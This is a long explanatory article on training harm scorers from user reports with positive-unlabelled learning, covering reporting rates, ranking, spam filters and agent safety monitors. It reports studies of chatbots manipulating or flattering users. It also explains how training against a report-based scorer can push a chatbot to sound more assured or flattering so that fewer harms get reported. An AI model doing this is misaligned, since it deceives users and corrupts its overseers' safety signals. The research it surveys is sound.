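# Learning harm scores from user reports, and the harms that go unreported

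## What a user report records and what it leaves out

Most large online services let people report content they think is bad. Email programs have a spam button, social networks have a "report" menu, and chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT have a thumbs-down icon under each answer. Companies use these reports to find material that breaks their rules, and some also train models on them. A model trained on past reports can score each new output (a post, email or chatbot answer) by how likely people are to report it. If people mostly report harmful things, the score is also a rough measure of risk, and the company doesn't have to pay anyone to label outputs as safe or unsafe. The reliability of that measure depends on which harms people report, and many go unreported.

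### Why companies train on reports

The usual alternative to a user report is a safety label, for which a trained rater or expert judges an output safe or unsafe under a written standard. Labels are expensive. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, a study of ChatGPT's feedback buttons, note that training on human judgements adds time and labour costs and requires large, diverse groups of raters. A written standard also covers only the harms its writers thought of.

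Each user report costs the company almost nothing and comes from real use. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) argue in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* that user reports reveal "unknown unknowns", problems that nobody at the company had thought to test for. Their main precedent is the US system for reporting adverse events after vaccination, which first revealed several clinically important side effects.

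Companies often collect user reports anyway. Google, in its *AI-Generated Content* policy for the Play app store, requires apps that generate content with AI to include an in-app report or flag button, and tells developers to use the reports in their filtering and moderation. The French company Mistral, in *How can I report harmful or illegal content?*, tells users that a report gives it the right to use the reported exchange to improve its services, for instance to keep them from generating such content again. According to Cooper and Zafiroglu, OpenAI combined users' feedback on false answers with additional labelled comparisons to train reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training, and these made GPT-4 less prone than GPT-3.5 to invent facts. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the users' feedback and how much from the labelled comparisons.

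One example illustrates the terms used from here on. Suppose a chatbot tells someone who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, that daily ibuprofen is fine. The combination can cause serious bleeding. A report is any signal by which a user marks an output as bad, such as a thumbs-down on this answer. If a pharmacist checks the answer against a written standard for medical advice and records "unsafe", that record is a safety label. A harm scorer is a model that gives each output a number, with higher numbers meant to indicate greater risk. It might give this answer 0.8 and a soup recipe 0.01. If another user gets the same answer, says thanks and closes the app, that answer is an unlabelled output, meaning one that nobody reported. If 1,000 people receive the answer and 20 report it, the reporting rate for this kind of harm is 2%.

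### From a harm to a report

Before a harmful output leads to a report, someone has to notice that something is wrong, object to it, find a channel for saying so, and think the report worth the effort. The reporting rate is the product of the probabilities of these steps:

reporting rate = P(notice) × P(object, given notice) × P(find a channel, given notice and object) × P(report, given all of these)

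Each probability applies only to the people who got through the steps before it. An experienced user may be both better at spotting a bad answer and more likely to know where the report button is. If so, multiplying the averages for all users would give a reporting rate that is too low.

The numbers in this example are invented. A chatbot produces 10,000 insulting answers and 10,000 answers with dangerous advice about medicines.

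| | Insults | Dangerous medicine advice |
|---|---|---|
| Notices | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Objects | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Finds a channel | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Thinks it worth the effort | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Reporting rate | 3.8% | 0.9% |
| Reports received | 380 | 90 |

The two harms are equally common, but anyone counting reports would conclude that insults are about four times as frequent as bad medical advice. If every user knew where to report, both reporting rates would double and the ratio would stay the same, because the difference arises from users failing to notice the bad medical advice.

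Data suggest that users often fail to report harms because they don't notice them. In *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026), 150 people planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot scripted to be manipulative at set points. Participants could flag any turn, but four in five never flagged a manipulative one. They flagged sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests, in only 4.0% of cases, although they followed the chatbot's steer in 77.0% of them. The 4.0% is not a clean measure of how many people noticed, because participants also had to object to the manipulation and bother to flag it, and human coders found that the chatbot had not always produced the scripted manipulation. Warnings shown at the moment of manipulation cut compliance from 71.7% to 53.7% without raising the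 number of flags, so some users can resist a bad output without reporting it.

Beginners are less able to report a chatbot's errors, because spotting an error takes some of the knowledge they came to the chatbot for. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) studied novices solving problems with a sycophantic chatbot and found that they did not notice when its agreeableness led them to rely on it too much.

Some users see what the chatbot is doing and like it. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) showed participants an assistant enthusiastically backing a risky decision to stop medication, and several accepted the praise as natural because they expected an assistant to be nice. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined over 500,000 interactions that users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude had rated with a thumb up or down. The share of thumbs-up was higher than average in conversations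 that could leave a user with false beliefs, or in which the user handed moral judgements or personal decisions to the chatbot. It was also higher where users appeared to have taken on false beliefs already. Ratings were well below average where users had acted on the chatbot's words, often by sending a message it had drafted, and those conversations often contained signs of regret. So people do object, but often only after they experience the consequences. Users chose whether to give a rating, and each rating applies to a whole conversation, so the ratings cannot show how the same users would have rated a better answer.

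A user who objects also needs a way to report the problem. In ChatGPT, according to OpenAI, a safety report starts with the thumbs-down, after which the user taps "Select an issue", chooses "Safety or Legal concern" and follows further prompts. A user who stops at the thumbs-down has recorded only displeasure, not a safety concern. Some users don't know they can give feedback at all. For *Feedback by Design*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 chatbot users. Five had little experience of complex tasks, and most of those five had not known that they could give feedback. People outside the conversation have even less access. Dai and colleagues would let relatives and affected non-users report too, and according to OpenAI's *How do I report harmful or illegal content in a shared link?*, anyone can report a chat that a user has shared by link, without signing in. But if a chatbot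 slanders someone in a private chat, that person will usually not know that the chat exists.

Reporting also takes effort, which deters some users. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 developers using a coding assistant inside Google. The developers gave a thumbs up or down on about 0.6% of some 36,000 turns, while an automated reading of their messages to the assistant found negative sentiment in about 7%, more than ten times the rate. Interviewees in *Feedback by Design* described restarting the chat, switching to another chatbot or fixing the work themselves because it was quicker. A service can also lower its own reporting rate by ignoring the reports it gets. *Cleaning Up the Streets* (Zhang, Montague and Jhaver, 2023) interviewed 25 people who flag social media posts. Several had become less willing to flag after platforms ignored them, and some worried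 about privacy or retaliation.

### Missed harms and mistaken reports

Users also report some harmless outputs. This error has different causes from the failure to report harmful ones.

User reports can differ from safety labels for several reasons. Some reports reflect disappointment with the answer. Nam and colleagues point out that a developer may be frustrated by a correct answer they do not understand, or satisfied with one that is subtly wrong, so one person's feedback can contain both errors. Other reports come from confusion about what the button means. In a thread on OpenAI's forum titled *I’m confused about the thumbs up/down in regards to the following message*, users ask about a content warning that invites a thumbs-down if the warning is mistaken. Anyone who follows that invitation puts a thumbs-down under an answer they consider fine. Some misreporting is deliberate. Participants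 told Zhang and colleagues of groups that file false reports to get marginalised users suspended, and one admitted that he might flag a post at a friend's request "without even checking it". Most of the interviewees also followed their own conscience and seldom consulted the platform's rules. When they disagree with the rules, their reports will not match the safety label, though it is not obvious that the user is wrong.

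Because harmless outputs vastly outnumber harmful ones, mistaken reports can outnumber correct ones even if users rarely make them. The invented chatbot's 20,000 harmful answers produce 470 reports. If it gives a million answers in total and users report just 0.2% of the 980,000 harmless ones, that adds 1,960 reports, and about four out of five reports concern something harmless.

OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* describes automated systems and trained experts who review what users send in. Such a review can turn reports into safety labels and remove the mistaken ones, but it doesn't cover the 19,530 harmful answers that never reached the reviewers.

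An answer that nobody reported may still be harmful. In *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, a survey of methods for learning from this kind of data, Bekker and Davis (2020) explain that an example without a label may be a true negative or a positive that the labelling process missed. They compare it to medical records, which list only diagnosed diseases. A record that does not mention diabetes may belong to a healthy person or to someone with diabetes who never went to the doctor. In the invented example, 2.00% of all answers are harmful, compared with 1.96% of unreported answers, so the company learns almost nothing about whether an answer is harmful from the lack of a report.

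A user who reports nothing may still be dissatisfied. For *ThoughtTrace*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 1,058 people to note their private reactions while they chatted with an AI model. One user, preparing for a conference trip, found the assistant's checklist generic and thought it had overlooked the conference, but their next message only asked for a structured breakdown. Neither a feedback button nor the text of the chat would have recorded the dissatisfaction.

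### Ordering a queue, measuring harm, training a chatbot

How much these gaps matter depends on the job the harm scorer has to do.

The least demanding job is ordering a review queue, where staff read the highest-scoring outputs first. The scores need not be correct as probabilities, as long as riskier outputs tend to come out on top. If every harmful output is equally likely to be reported, an assumption known as constant reporting, and nobody reports harmless ones, then

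P(reported) = c × P(harmful)

for every output, where c is the reporting rate. Multiplying by a constant leaves the order alone, so Bekker and Davis can state that a model which merely predicts reports ranks outputs exactly as a model of harm would. Uneven reporting breaks this. With the invented rates, an answer that is certainly dangerous medical advice has a 0.9% chance of a report, while one with a 30% chance of being an insult has a 1.1% chance (0.30 × 3.8%) and goes ahead of it in the queue. The damage is limited to some extent, because a person reads each output before anything happens to it, though an answer far enough down the list may never get a reader.

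Estimating how common harm is requires c to be known as well as constant. The harmful share is the proportion of all outputs that are harmful, and it equals the proportion that users correctly reported divided by the reporting rate. The invented chatbot had 470 correct reports per million answers. At its true average reporting rate of 2.35%, the harmful share is 2%. A company that believed its users reported a tenth of all harms would calculate 0.47%, and it could not detect the error from the reports alone. Dai and colleagues accept the same limit for complaints on social media, which can reveal a problem but cannot establish its absolute prevalence without separate data on usage. To measure harm, somebody must therefore look at outputs that nobody reported or find another source of information about the reporting rate.

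A scorer used to train a chatbot has to meet a higher standard than one used only to measure harm, because training changes the chatbot's answers to improve their scores. A scorer trained on reports predicts the chance of harm multiplied by the chance that a user notices, objects, finds the button and bothers to press it. Training can lower this product by making answers less harmful, but also by making wrong answers sound more assured, so that fewer users notice, or more flattering, so that fewer object. The reporting rate changes as the chatbot changes, so a correction based on earlier answers may fail on new ones. The scorer therefore has to separate harm from the likelihood of a report, even for kinds of answers that were rare or absent when users filed the reports.

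It remains uncertain how strong this pull is in practice. Sharma, McCain and colleagues tested a preference model, a type of reward model, that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite answers that undermine a user's own judgement, generated 32 answers to each, and used the preference model to choose among them. Choosing from more candidates did not change the rate of such answers much. The model showed no strong preference for them, although raw thumbs ratings would suggest one, and it did not reliably screen them out.

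## How a ranking is learned from reports without safety labels

A company that has reports but no safety labels can train a model to predict which outputs users will report, and use the predictions as harm scores. This is positive-unlabelled learning, which trains a classifier or ranker on known positives (here, the reported outputs) and an unlabelled mix of positives and negatives (the outputs nobody reported). Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, proved that such a model can rank outputs correctly even though some of the examples it treats as harmless are harmful. Their own problem was to find proteins missing from a specialised database, which listed over 4,000 proteins involved in signalling across cell membranes, when nobody kept a list of proteins that did not belong in it.

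### Why a model of reports can rank by harm

Let x stand for everything the model can see about an output, such as its text and the conversation around it. Users may report harmful outputs and harmless ones, so the chance of a report has two parts (the vertical bar means "given"):

P(reported | x) = P(harmful | x) × P(reported | x, harmful) + P(harmless | x) × P(reported | x, harmless)

Under the constant-reporting assumption, P(reported | x, harmful) is the same number c for every output. If users also never report anything harmless, the second product is zero, which leaves the formula already used for the review queue:

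P(reported | x) = c × P(harmful | x)

A model trained to predict reports estimates the left-hand side, and it needs only a record of which outputs users reported. Its scores are c times the probability of harm, so they are too low but in the right order. If c is 2%, an output that is certainly harmful should score 0.02, and one that is harmful with probability 0.5 should score 0.01. No output should score above c, so low scores alone don't mean that the model has failed.

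Users can report some harmless outputs by mistake without changing the ranking. If they do so at a constant rate f, the chance of a report becomes f + (c − f) × P(harmful | x), which still rises with the probability of harm as long as c is larger than f. Mistaken reports can distort the ranking when they concentrate on particular kinds of harmless output.

Elkan and Noto tested the method on 2,453 records from the specialised protein database and 4,906 picked at random from a general one. They had already checked the random records by hand and found 348 that belonged in the specialised database. A classifier trained without that knowledge reached an AUC of 0.9895, compared with 0.9912 for one trained on the full labels. AUC is the probability that a scorer ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. For a harm scorer, the positives are harmful outputs. The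 test was fairly easy because the known positives made up 88% of all positives in the data. The developers whom Nam and colleagues studied rated 0.6% of their turns, including thumbs-up ratings. The proof holds for any c above zero, but at such rates a model has far fewer positive examples to learn from.

### Estimating the reporting rate

The company has to divide a score by c, the fraction of harmful outputs that get reported, to turn it into a probability of harm. Elkan and Noto estimate c by setting aside some of the data and averaging the trained model's scores for the reported outputs in it. They reason that a reported output is certainly harmful, so its score should equal c. In a simulation where the true value of c was 20%, averaging over just 20 such outputs gave an estimate of 19.3%.

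The reasoning requires both that no reports are mistaken and that x is enough to establish that a reported output is harmful. The second condition may fail because the model scores an output from x alone, and harmful and harmless outputs may have the same x. If outputs resembling the reported ones are harmful 60% of the time on average, the average score is 0.6 × c, and a company that takes it for c will overestimate the harmful share by two thirds. Elkan and Noto also consider using the highest score in the held-back data. That requires only one output whose harm is certain from x, but it relies on a single noisy score, and they prefer the average.

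Without an assumption of this kind, we cannot determine c, however many reports we have. Suppose users report 1% of one kind of answer and 0.1% of another. Perhaps the first kind is always harmful, the second is harmful 10% of the time, and users report 1% of harmful answers. But we would see the same reports if the two kinds were harmful 20% and 2% of the time and users reported 5% of harmful answers. The harmful share of each kind is five times as large in the first case, but the first kind ranks as more harmful in both.

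Bekker and Davis list the assumptions that researchers make to solve this problem. The strongest is that harmful and harmless outputs never look alike. A weaker one is that some recognisable kind of output, which they call an anchor set, is always harmful, so the proportion of it that users report equals c. A chatbot company might use as its anchor set answers that repeat medical advice pharmacists have already judged unsafe. This requires some safety labels, though, and the resulting reporting rate applies to other harms, such as insults, only if users report them just as often. Other information, such as the location and time of reports about flooding in New York City, can sometimes replace labels.

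### Correcting for hidden harms during training

A model that predicts reports treats every unreported output as an example of harmlessness. Another family of methods corrects for the harmful outputs among them while the model is training. Training reduces an average penalty for wrong scores, which statisticians call the risk. If h is the harmful share and every output had a safety label, the risk would be

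risk = h × (average penalty on harmful outputs) + (1 − h) × (average penalty on harmless outputs)

Without labelled harmless outputs, nobody can compute the last part directly. But the pool of all outputs is a mixture of harmful and harmless ones in known proportions, if h is known. One can therefore pretend that the whole pool is harmless, add up the penalties, and subtract what the harmful outputs contributed. Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, set out the result, which in simplified notation is

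risk = h × A + B − h × C

A is the average penalty on reported outputs when they are treated as harmful. Reducing it raises their scores. B is the average penalty on the whole pool when every output is treated as harmless. Reducing it lowers every score, including those of harmful outputs that nobody reported. C is the average penalty on reported outputs when they are treated as harmless. The reported outputs are taken to represent all harmful ones, so subtracting h × C cancels the part of B that comes from harmful outputs.

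Suppose 10% of outputs are harmful, the scorer flags 80% of these and 5% of the harmless ones, and each mistake adds 1 to the loss. With full labels, the risk is 0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.065. Without labels, h × A is 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02, and B, the proportion of all outputs that the scorer flags, is 0.125. B includes the harmful outputs that were correctly flagged, and subtracting h × C = 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.08 cancels them. The result, 0.02 + 0.125 − 0.08, is again 0.065. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over random samples equals the true risk.

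It can still go badly wrong with a large neural network and few reports. The network can memorise the reported outputs, flag those and flag nothing else. A is then 0, B is close to 0 and C is 1, so the estimated risk is about −0.10. A negative average penalty is impossible, yet training will move towards it, although the network has learned nothing about unreported harms. Kiryo and colleagues noticed that B − h × C stands for the penalty on harmless outputs, which can't be less than zero, and they put a floor under it:

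risk = h × A + max(0, B − h × C)

Training uses small batches of data. When B − h × C falls too far below zero on a batch, the algorithm takes a step that raises that part of the risk, which undoes some of the memorising. The floor makes the estimate slightly too high on average, but this error shrinks exponentially as the data grow.

Kiryo and colleagues tested both versions on images of handwritten digits, with 100 labelled even digits and 59,900 unlabelled digits of both kinds. When a flexible network was trained with the uncorrected risk, its training risk fell below zero, and it ended with a higher error on new digits than a network trained on 100 labelled even digits and 50 labelled odd ones. The network trained with the corrected risk ended with the lowest error of the three. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data with Arbitrary Positive Shift* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2020) later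 replaced the floor with the absolute value of B − h × C, which penalises negative values automatically. This procedure was simpler, and its accuracy was similar or slightly better.

Both corrections require a value for h, which a company cannot get from reports alone. They also assume that reported outputs are typical of all harmful outputs. If most reports concern insults, h × C cancels the penalty on unreported insults, but B still lowers the harm scores of dangerous medical advice.

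### Ranking reported outputs above unreported ones

If the company only wants a ranking, it can avoid h by training on pairs. The algorithm draws one reported and one unreported output and penalises the scorer when the unreported one scores higher. *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence* (Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues, 2026) uses a smooth penalty between 0 and 1 that depends on the difference between the two scores, so that ordinary training methods can reduce it step by step.

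Some of the unreported outputs are harmful too, so some of these comparisons are wrong. To see why they do no harm to the ranking, suppose that reporting is constant, which makes the reported outputs a random sample of the harmful ones. Compare one of them with an output drawn at random from the whole pool. With probability 1 − h the second output is harmless, and the harmful one scores higher with a probability equal to the true AUC. With probability h the second output is harmful as well, and two randomly drawn harmful outputs are equally likely to come out in either order. Counting ties as half, this gives

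AUC against unlabelled data = (1 − h) × true AUC + h/2

A scorer with a higher AUC against unlabelled data therefore has a higher true AUC, whatever the pool's harmful share h. A true AUC of 0.90 is measured as 0.892 if 2% of the pool is harmful, and as 0.78 if 30% is. When the comparison uses only unreported outputs, h is the harmful share among those, which is slightly lower.

Jain, White and Radivojac (2017), in *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, derive the same identity and illustrate the gap between measured and true AUC with eight scored examples. Three are labelled positive, and one of the five unlabelled examples is also positive. The AUC is 0.80 when the unlabelled examples are treated as negatives and 0.9375 with the true labels. Solving the identity for the true AUC gives 0.875 rather than 0.9375 because the identity holds only on average,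 and a sample of eight can easily deviate from it.

Mistaken reports widen the gap. If b is the proportion of reports that concern something harmful, the more general formula of Jain and colleagues amounts to

AUC against unlabelled data = 1/2 + (b − h) × (true AUC − 1/2)

The invented chatbot that received 470 correct and 1,960 mistaken reports has a b of 19% and an h of 2%. If the correct reports were a random sample of its harmful outputs, and the mistaken reports a random sample of its harmless ones, a scorer with a true AUC of 0.90 would appear to have an AUC of 0.57. A company that saw that number might discard a good scorer. Jain and colleagues ran experiments on twelve public datasets, with up to a quarter of the labelled positives wrong. The uncorrected AUC was consistently too low, and it fell further as the errors increased. Their correction recovered the true AUC well, even when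 they used estimates of b and h.

Researchers have disagreed about whether training can simply treat unlabelled data as negative. *Weakly Supervised AUC Optimization* (2023) argues that it can.

 

That proof shows that the count of wrongly ordered pairs falls exactly when the true count does. Sakai, Niu and Sugiyama (2017), in *Semi-Supervised AUC Optimization based on Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, object that a 2011 method of this kind, built on an algorithm called the ranking SVM, produces a biased classifier. Both can be right, because whether the method is biased depends on the penalty it uses. With the smooth penalty of Kumagai and colleagues, the penalties for the two possible orders of a pair always add up to 1, so pairs of harmful outputs contribute a constant and don't affect training. The ranking SVM's penalty keeps growing with the gap in scores, so training pulls the scores of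 harmful outputs together unless the method subtracts the contribution of those pairs, as Sakai and colleagues do.

### When reporting rates differ

All of this rests on constant reporting, which Kumagai and colleagues say is seldom met in practice. If the reporting rate e(x) varies from output to output and users never report harmless ones, the chance of a report is

P(reported | x) = e(x) × P(harmful | x)

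Differences in reporting rates can reverse the order of two answers if they are large enough compared with the differences in risk. An answer that is twice as likely to be harmful as another still ranks higher if its reporting rate is more than half the other's. If it is ten times as likely to be harmful, its reporting rate only has to be more than a tenth of the other's. Below that threshold, the answer less likely to be harmful ranks higher. If both answers are certain to be harmful, their order depends only on their reporting rates.

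Bekker and Davis prove that the order is preserved if the reporting rate rises with the probability of harm. They think this assumption is natural in many applications, since doctors, for example, more often miss diseases with few symptoms. The assumption is less convincing for chatbots, because the probability of harm in the formula depends on the information available to the model, while the reporting rate depends on what the user notices and minds. The text of an answer about warfarin and ibuprofen may make the danger certain to anyone who knows pharmacology, but the user who asked may be unaware of it.

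An invented chatbot that gives 100,000 answers shows how much this can matter. Suppose a model has learned the chance of a report perfectly for each kind of answer:

| Kind of answer | Number | Users report | Expected reports | Place in the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insults (harmful) | 1,000 | 10% | 100 | 1 to 1,000 |
| Justified refusals (harmless) | 2,000 | 1% | 20 | 1,001 to 3,000 |
| Flattering but dangerous medical advice (harmful) | 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 | 3,001 to 4,000 |
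| Ordinary answers (harmless) | 96,000 | 0.02% | about 19 | 4,001 to 100,000 |

The insults rank above all 98,000 harmless answers. The dangerous advice ranks below the 2,000 refusals but above the 96,000 ordinary answers, which are 98% of the harmless ones. Averaging 100% and 98% gives an AUC of about 0.99. But if reviewers only have time for the top 3,000 answers, they will read every insult and every refusal and none of the dangerous advice. The AUC stays high because refusals are only about 2% of the harmless answers, even though they make up two thirds of what the reviewers read.

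Dividing the scores by c does not correct the ranking. If the company sets c to 10%, the reporting rate for insults, it will conclude that each piece of dangerous advice has a 1% chance of being harmful. To move the advice above the refusals, users would have to report it more than ten times as often, or the company would have to recognise complaints about refusals and discard them.

A real model would probably do worse than this perfect one. On average, 1,000 answers containing dangerous advice would produce one report, and there is a 37% chance that they would produce none. The model would then have no reported examples to show that this advice is riskier than an ordinary answer.

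Kumagai and colleagues propose a correction that uses a judgement of how likely each reported output is to be harmful. The judgement could come from several raters or from a language model, and it only has to put the outputs in the right order, not give correct probabilities. Their method weights each report by the probability of harm divided by the probability of a report. In the example, each report of an insult would get a weight of 10 and the one report of dangerous advice a weight of 1,000, so both kinds of harm would count equally in training. Reports of refusals would get no weight if the raters recognised the refusals as justified. But the method requires every kind of harmful output to have some chance of being reported, and in this example half of the total weight would come from a single report.

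According to *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration*, existing corrections either need estimates of each example's reporting rate, as ImplicitRM and CausalRM do for chatbot feedback, or make overly restrictive assumptions about which positives get labels. Hammoudeh and Lowd deal with harms that change over time, as when spammers alter their messages to get past a filter. Their method needs a second, newer pool of unlabelled data and assumes that harmless outputs have stayed the same. It then treats anything that doesn't resemble the old harmless outputs as harmful. This can catch new kinds of spam, but a harm that went unreported in the old pool would be treated as harmless in the new one.

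### Choosing a model without labelled negatives

Training a scorer means choosing between many versions of it, with different settings and lengths of training. Developers usually test each version on labelled examples, which a company without safety labels does not have. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms*, point out that many published methods were nonetheless tuned on data that included labelled negatives. They compared 17 algorithms on two sets of photographs and two smaller datasets of other kinds, and chose the settings in three ways.

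One way to choose settings was by the AUC against unlabelled data, which does not require knowing the harmful share. Another was by a substitute for accuracy, calculated as twice the harmful share times the proportion of labelled positives that the model flags, plus the proportion of all examples that it does not flag. On average this sum exceeds the true accuracy by exactly the harmful share, so it ranks models correctly if that share is known. For comparison, Wang and colleagues also chose settings with the true labels.

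The stand-ins often worked nearly as well as the true labels, provided that they matched the purpose. On one task with small photographs, selecting an algorithm called P3MIX-E by its AUC against unlabelled data gave a true AUC of 0.926 but an accuracy of 50%, no better than guessing. The model ranked the pictures well, but its cut-off between positive and negative was badly placed. That would be fine for a review queue, where staff start at the top and stop when they run out of time, but not for a company that wanted to block outputs automatically. The stand-ins also sometimes failed outright. Another algorithm, Holistic-PU, reached an AUC of 0.906 when the researchers chose its settings with true labels, but at most 0.695 with either stand-in.

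No algorithm was best in every test, and some older ones still did well. On the same task, with settings chosen by the stand-in for accuracy, the 2017 method of Kiryo and colleagues had an AUC of 0.926, which was higher than several methods from 2022 and 2023 but below the best result of 0.949.

Wang and colleagues also found a flaw in earlier comparisons. Some algorithms are designed for an unlabelled pool that contains positives in their natural proportion, but researchers often remove the labelled positives from the pool, which leaves too few positives in it. Putting them back raised the accuracy of the unbiased method from 80.2% to 85.9% on the photograph task. With user reports the effect would usually be small, because removing the reported outputs would take so few harmful ones out of the pool.

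More seriously, the guarantee for choosing by AUC against unlabelled data depends on a constant reporting rate. In the example of 100,000 answers, the model that predicts reports perfectly has an AUC of 0.922 for reported answers against the whole pool. A model that ranks both the insults and the dangerous advice above all the harmless answers is better, but its AUC is 0.921. The company would choose the model that misses the dangerous advice, and more data of the same kind would only make it more confident in that choice.

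### Ranking the alarms of AI agents

*Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (Yan, Gao and colleagues, October 2026) shows what happens when the known positives differ systematically from the ones a company is looking for. The study covers AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks through software tools, and automated monitors that raise an alarm when an agent seems to do something unsafe. These alarms are not user reports, so the study provides no evidence about what users notice or object to, but it does test positive-unlabelled ranking on safety data with constant reporting ruled out from the start.

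The monitors were cautious, and 39% to 58% of their alarms were false, meaning that the behaviour was safe. Yan and colleagues wanted to rank these false alarms first so that reviewers could clear them first. "Positive" therefore means safe here, whereas for a harm scorer it means harmful. For each of four combinations of monitor and dataset, the researchers had 40 records of agent behaviour verified as safe that had raised no alarm, and several hundred unlabelled alarms for training. The test set contained 510 other alarms, of which 239 were false.

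Every verified record had passed the monitor and every false alarm had failed it, so a model trained to tell the verified records from the alarms may just learn to imitate the monitor. Yan and colleagues' method shifts the verified records towards the monitor's boundary between alarm and no alarm, and pushes alarms that look possibly false down the ranking less strongly. It then combines the rankings of three separately trained models into one, and adjusts the result using similarities between the alarms.

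If reviewers read the top 5% of each list, 27 alarms in all, they would find an average of 22.7 false alarms over three runs with the new method and 17.0 with PULDA, the best existing method. They would find 12.7 with the method of Kiryo and colleagues, which is about what a random order would yield, and 12 with either the monitors' own scores or a method that estimates how the labelled examples were selected. Over the whole list the gains were smaller, with an average AUC of 0.617 for the new method and 0.594 for PULDA.

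A larger test used 4,054 alarms from another benchmark, 638 of them false. Among the 200 or so alarms in the top 5% of its ranking, the new method found 94 false ones, while PULDA found 66. More than half of the alarms at the top of the new method's list were therefore genuine, and a company that dismissed them without review would have ignored real safety problems. Yan and colleagues intend the ranking only to set the order of review, and leave every alarm in force until a person has looked at it. In the main test, increasing the number of verified safe records per combination from 10 to 80 raised the ranking's average precision, a measure that gives extra weight to the top of the list, from 0.593 to 0.665.

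## Spam buttons and abuse flags: early scorers trained on reports

Email providers trained models on user reports long before chatbots had thumbs-down buttons. By 2009, Yahoo Mail and Gmail were training their spam filters on messages that users marked as spam or not spam. Most users gave very little feedback, according to *Collaborative spam filtering with the hashing trick* (Attenberg, Weinberger and colleagues, 2009), so the filters had to pool it. Websites with public discussions collected flags on abusive posts. Reports still feed filters and review queues, alongside automated detection and human reviewers, and Google's policy for AI apps extends the practice to generated content. The older services are useful to study because researchers could often compare the reports with careful labels or moderators' decisions.

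### Spam filters and mistaken users

Researchers first tested spam filters with an imaginary user who corrected every mistake immediately and accurately. The standard tests, run by an evaluation series called TREC, used this method. *The TREC 2006 Spam Filter Evaluation Track* (2007) acknowledged that real users would report only some mistakes, and would report those late. It included a test with delayed feedback.

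Sculley and Cormack (2008) found in *Filtering Email Spam in the Presence of Noisy User Feedback* that errors in user feedback could harm or even break spam filters that were nearly perfect with accurate labels. They tested random errors, which they added themselves, and real errors made by volunteers on the web who had judged messages from the energy company Enron. The TREC organisers had already labelled these messages carefully, and the volunteers got 6.7% of the labels wrong.

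Random and real label errors both did substantial damage to spam filters, and real errors did more, according to the summary in *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth* (Cormack and Kołcz, 2009). Several repairs helped, but none brought a filter close to its performance with accurate labels. Making a support vector machine, a standard type of classifier, fit its training examples less closely worked well against random errors but only moderately against real ones.

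Real labelling errors would plausibly be worse for a filter than random ones. Spammers send many near-identical copies of a message. If users mislabel 5% of the copies at random, the other 95% still have the right label, and a filter that doesn't react too strongly to any one example will learn it. But if most users mistake a certain kind of newsletter for spam, most copies will have the wrong label. *Genre-based decomposition of email class noise* confirmed that labelling errors in email depend substantially on the content of the message.

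Cormack and Kołcz nevertheless doubted that real errors did more damage. They trained 17 filters on the volunteers' labels for some 80,000 messages and tested them against the TREC labels. The repairs worked better than the earlier study had suggested. When comparing a spam message with a legitimate one, one filter ranked the pair in the wrong order 1.25% of the time. Slowing its learning to a tenth of the usual rate cut this to 0.14%. Training many copies of a filter on different parts of the data and combining their scores also helped, cutting the support vector machine's wrongly ordered pairs from 2.06% to 0.30%.

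That last result still looked mediocre, and Cormack and Kołcz suspected that the test labels were at fault. They combined the output of all the filters into a new set of labels, and against these the repaired support vector machine ordered only 0.041% of pairs wrongly, the best result of any filter. They acknowledge that labels made this way could contain errors that the filters share. But the same filter also came first when they compared the filters two at a time and used the volunteers' or TREC's labels to settle disagreements. They estimated its true error rate at between about 0.9% and 3.6%, lower than that of the labels it had learned from.

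These results are mostly about mistaken feedback rather than missing feedback. The volunteers judged each message they were shown, whereas a company with a spam button has to assume that unreported messages are fine. Cormack and Kołcz thought that labels obtained this way might contain even more errors.

Even careful users disagree about what counts as spam. *Personalized Spam Filtering for Gray Mail* (2008) examined messages that some people want and others don't, and found that the best possible single filter would do poorly on them. With a simple model of each user's preferences added, the filter caught as much as 40% more spam. In *Autonomous Personal Filtering Improves Global Spam Filter Performance*, Cormack and Mojdeh found that a filter trained only on its owner's feedback beat three leading filters that served everyone.

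A click on the spam button therefore records that someone does not want a message, even if the message is harmless. The email security company Cloudmark wrote in *The Underused Unsubscribe* that it received more reports about legitimate businesses contacting their customers than about pharmacy spammers. A spam filter can reasonably block mail that people don't want, but a harm scorer trained on such clicks would rate a shop's newsletter as more harmful than an advertisement for fake pills.

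### Flags on Yahoo Answers

On Yahoo Answers, a question-and-answer site, anyone could flag a post that broke the rules, and human inspectors checked flagged posts before deleting them. In *The Social World of Content Abusers in Community Question Answering*, Kayes, Kourtellis and colleagues (2015) analysed 10 million flags from 2012 and 2013. They also had data on 1.5 million active users, about 9% of whom Yahoo suspended.

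Kayes and colleagues tested whether the flags were valid by counting how many flags each user had received and how many of those the inspectors had upheld. The correlation between the two counts was 0.90 for questions and 0.87 for answers. When they made the same comparison for the flags each user had filed, the correlation was 0.80 for questions and 0.92 for answers. They concluded that a flagged post very probably broke the rules.

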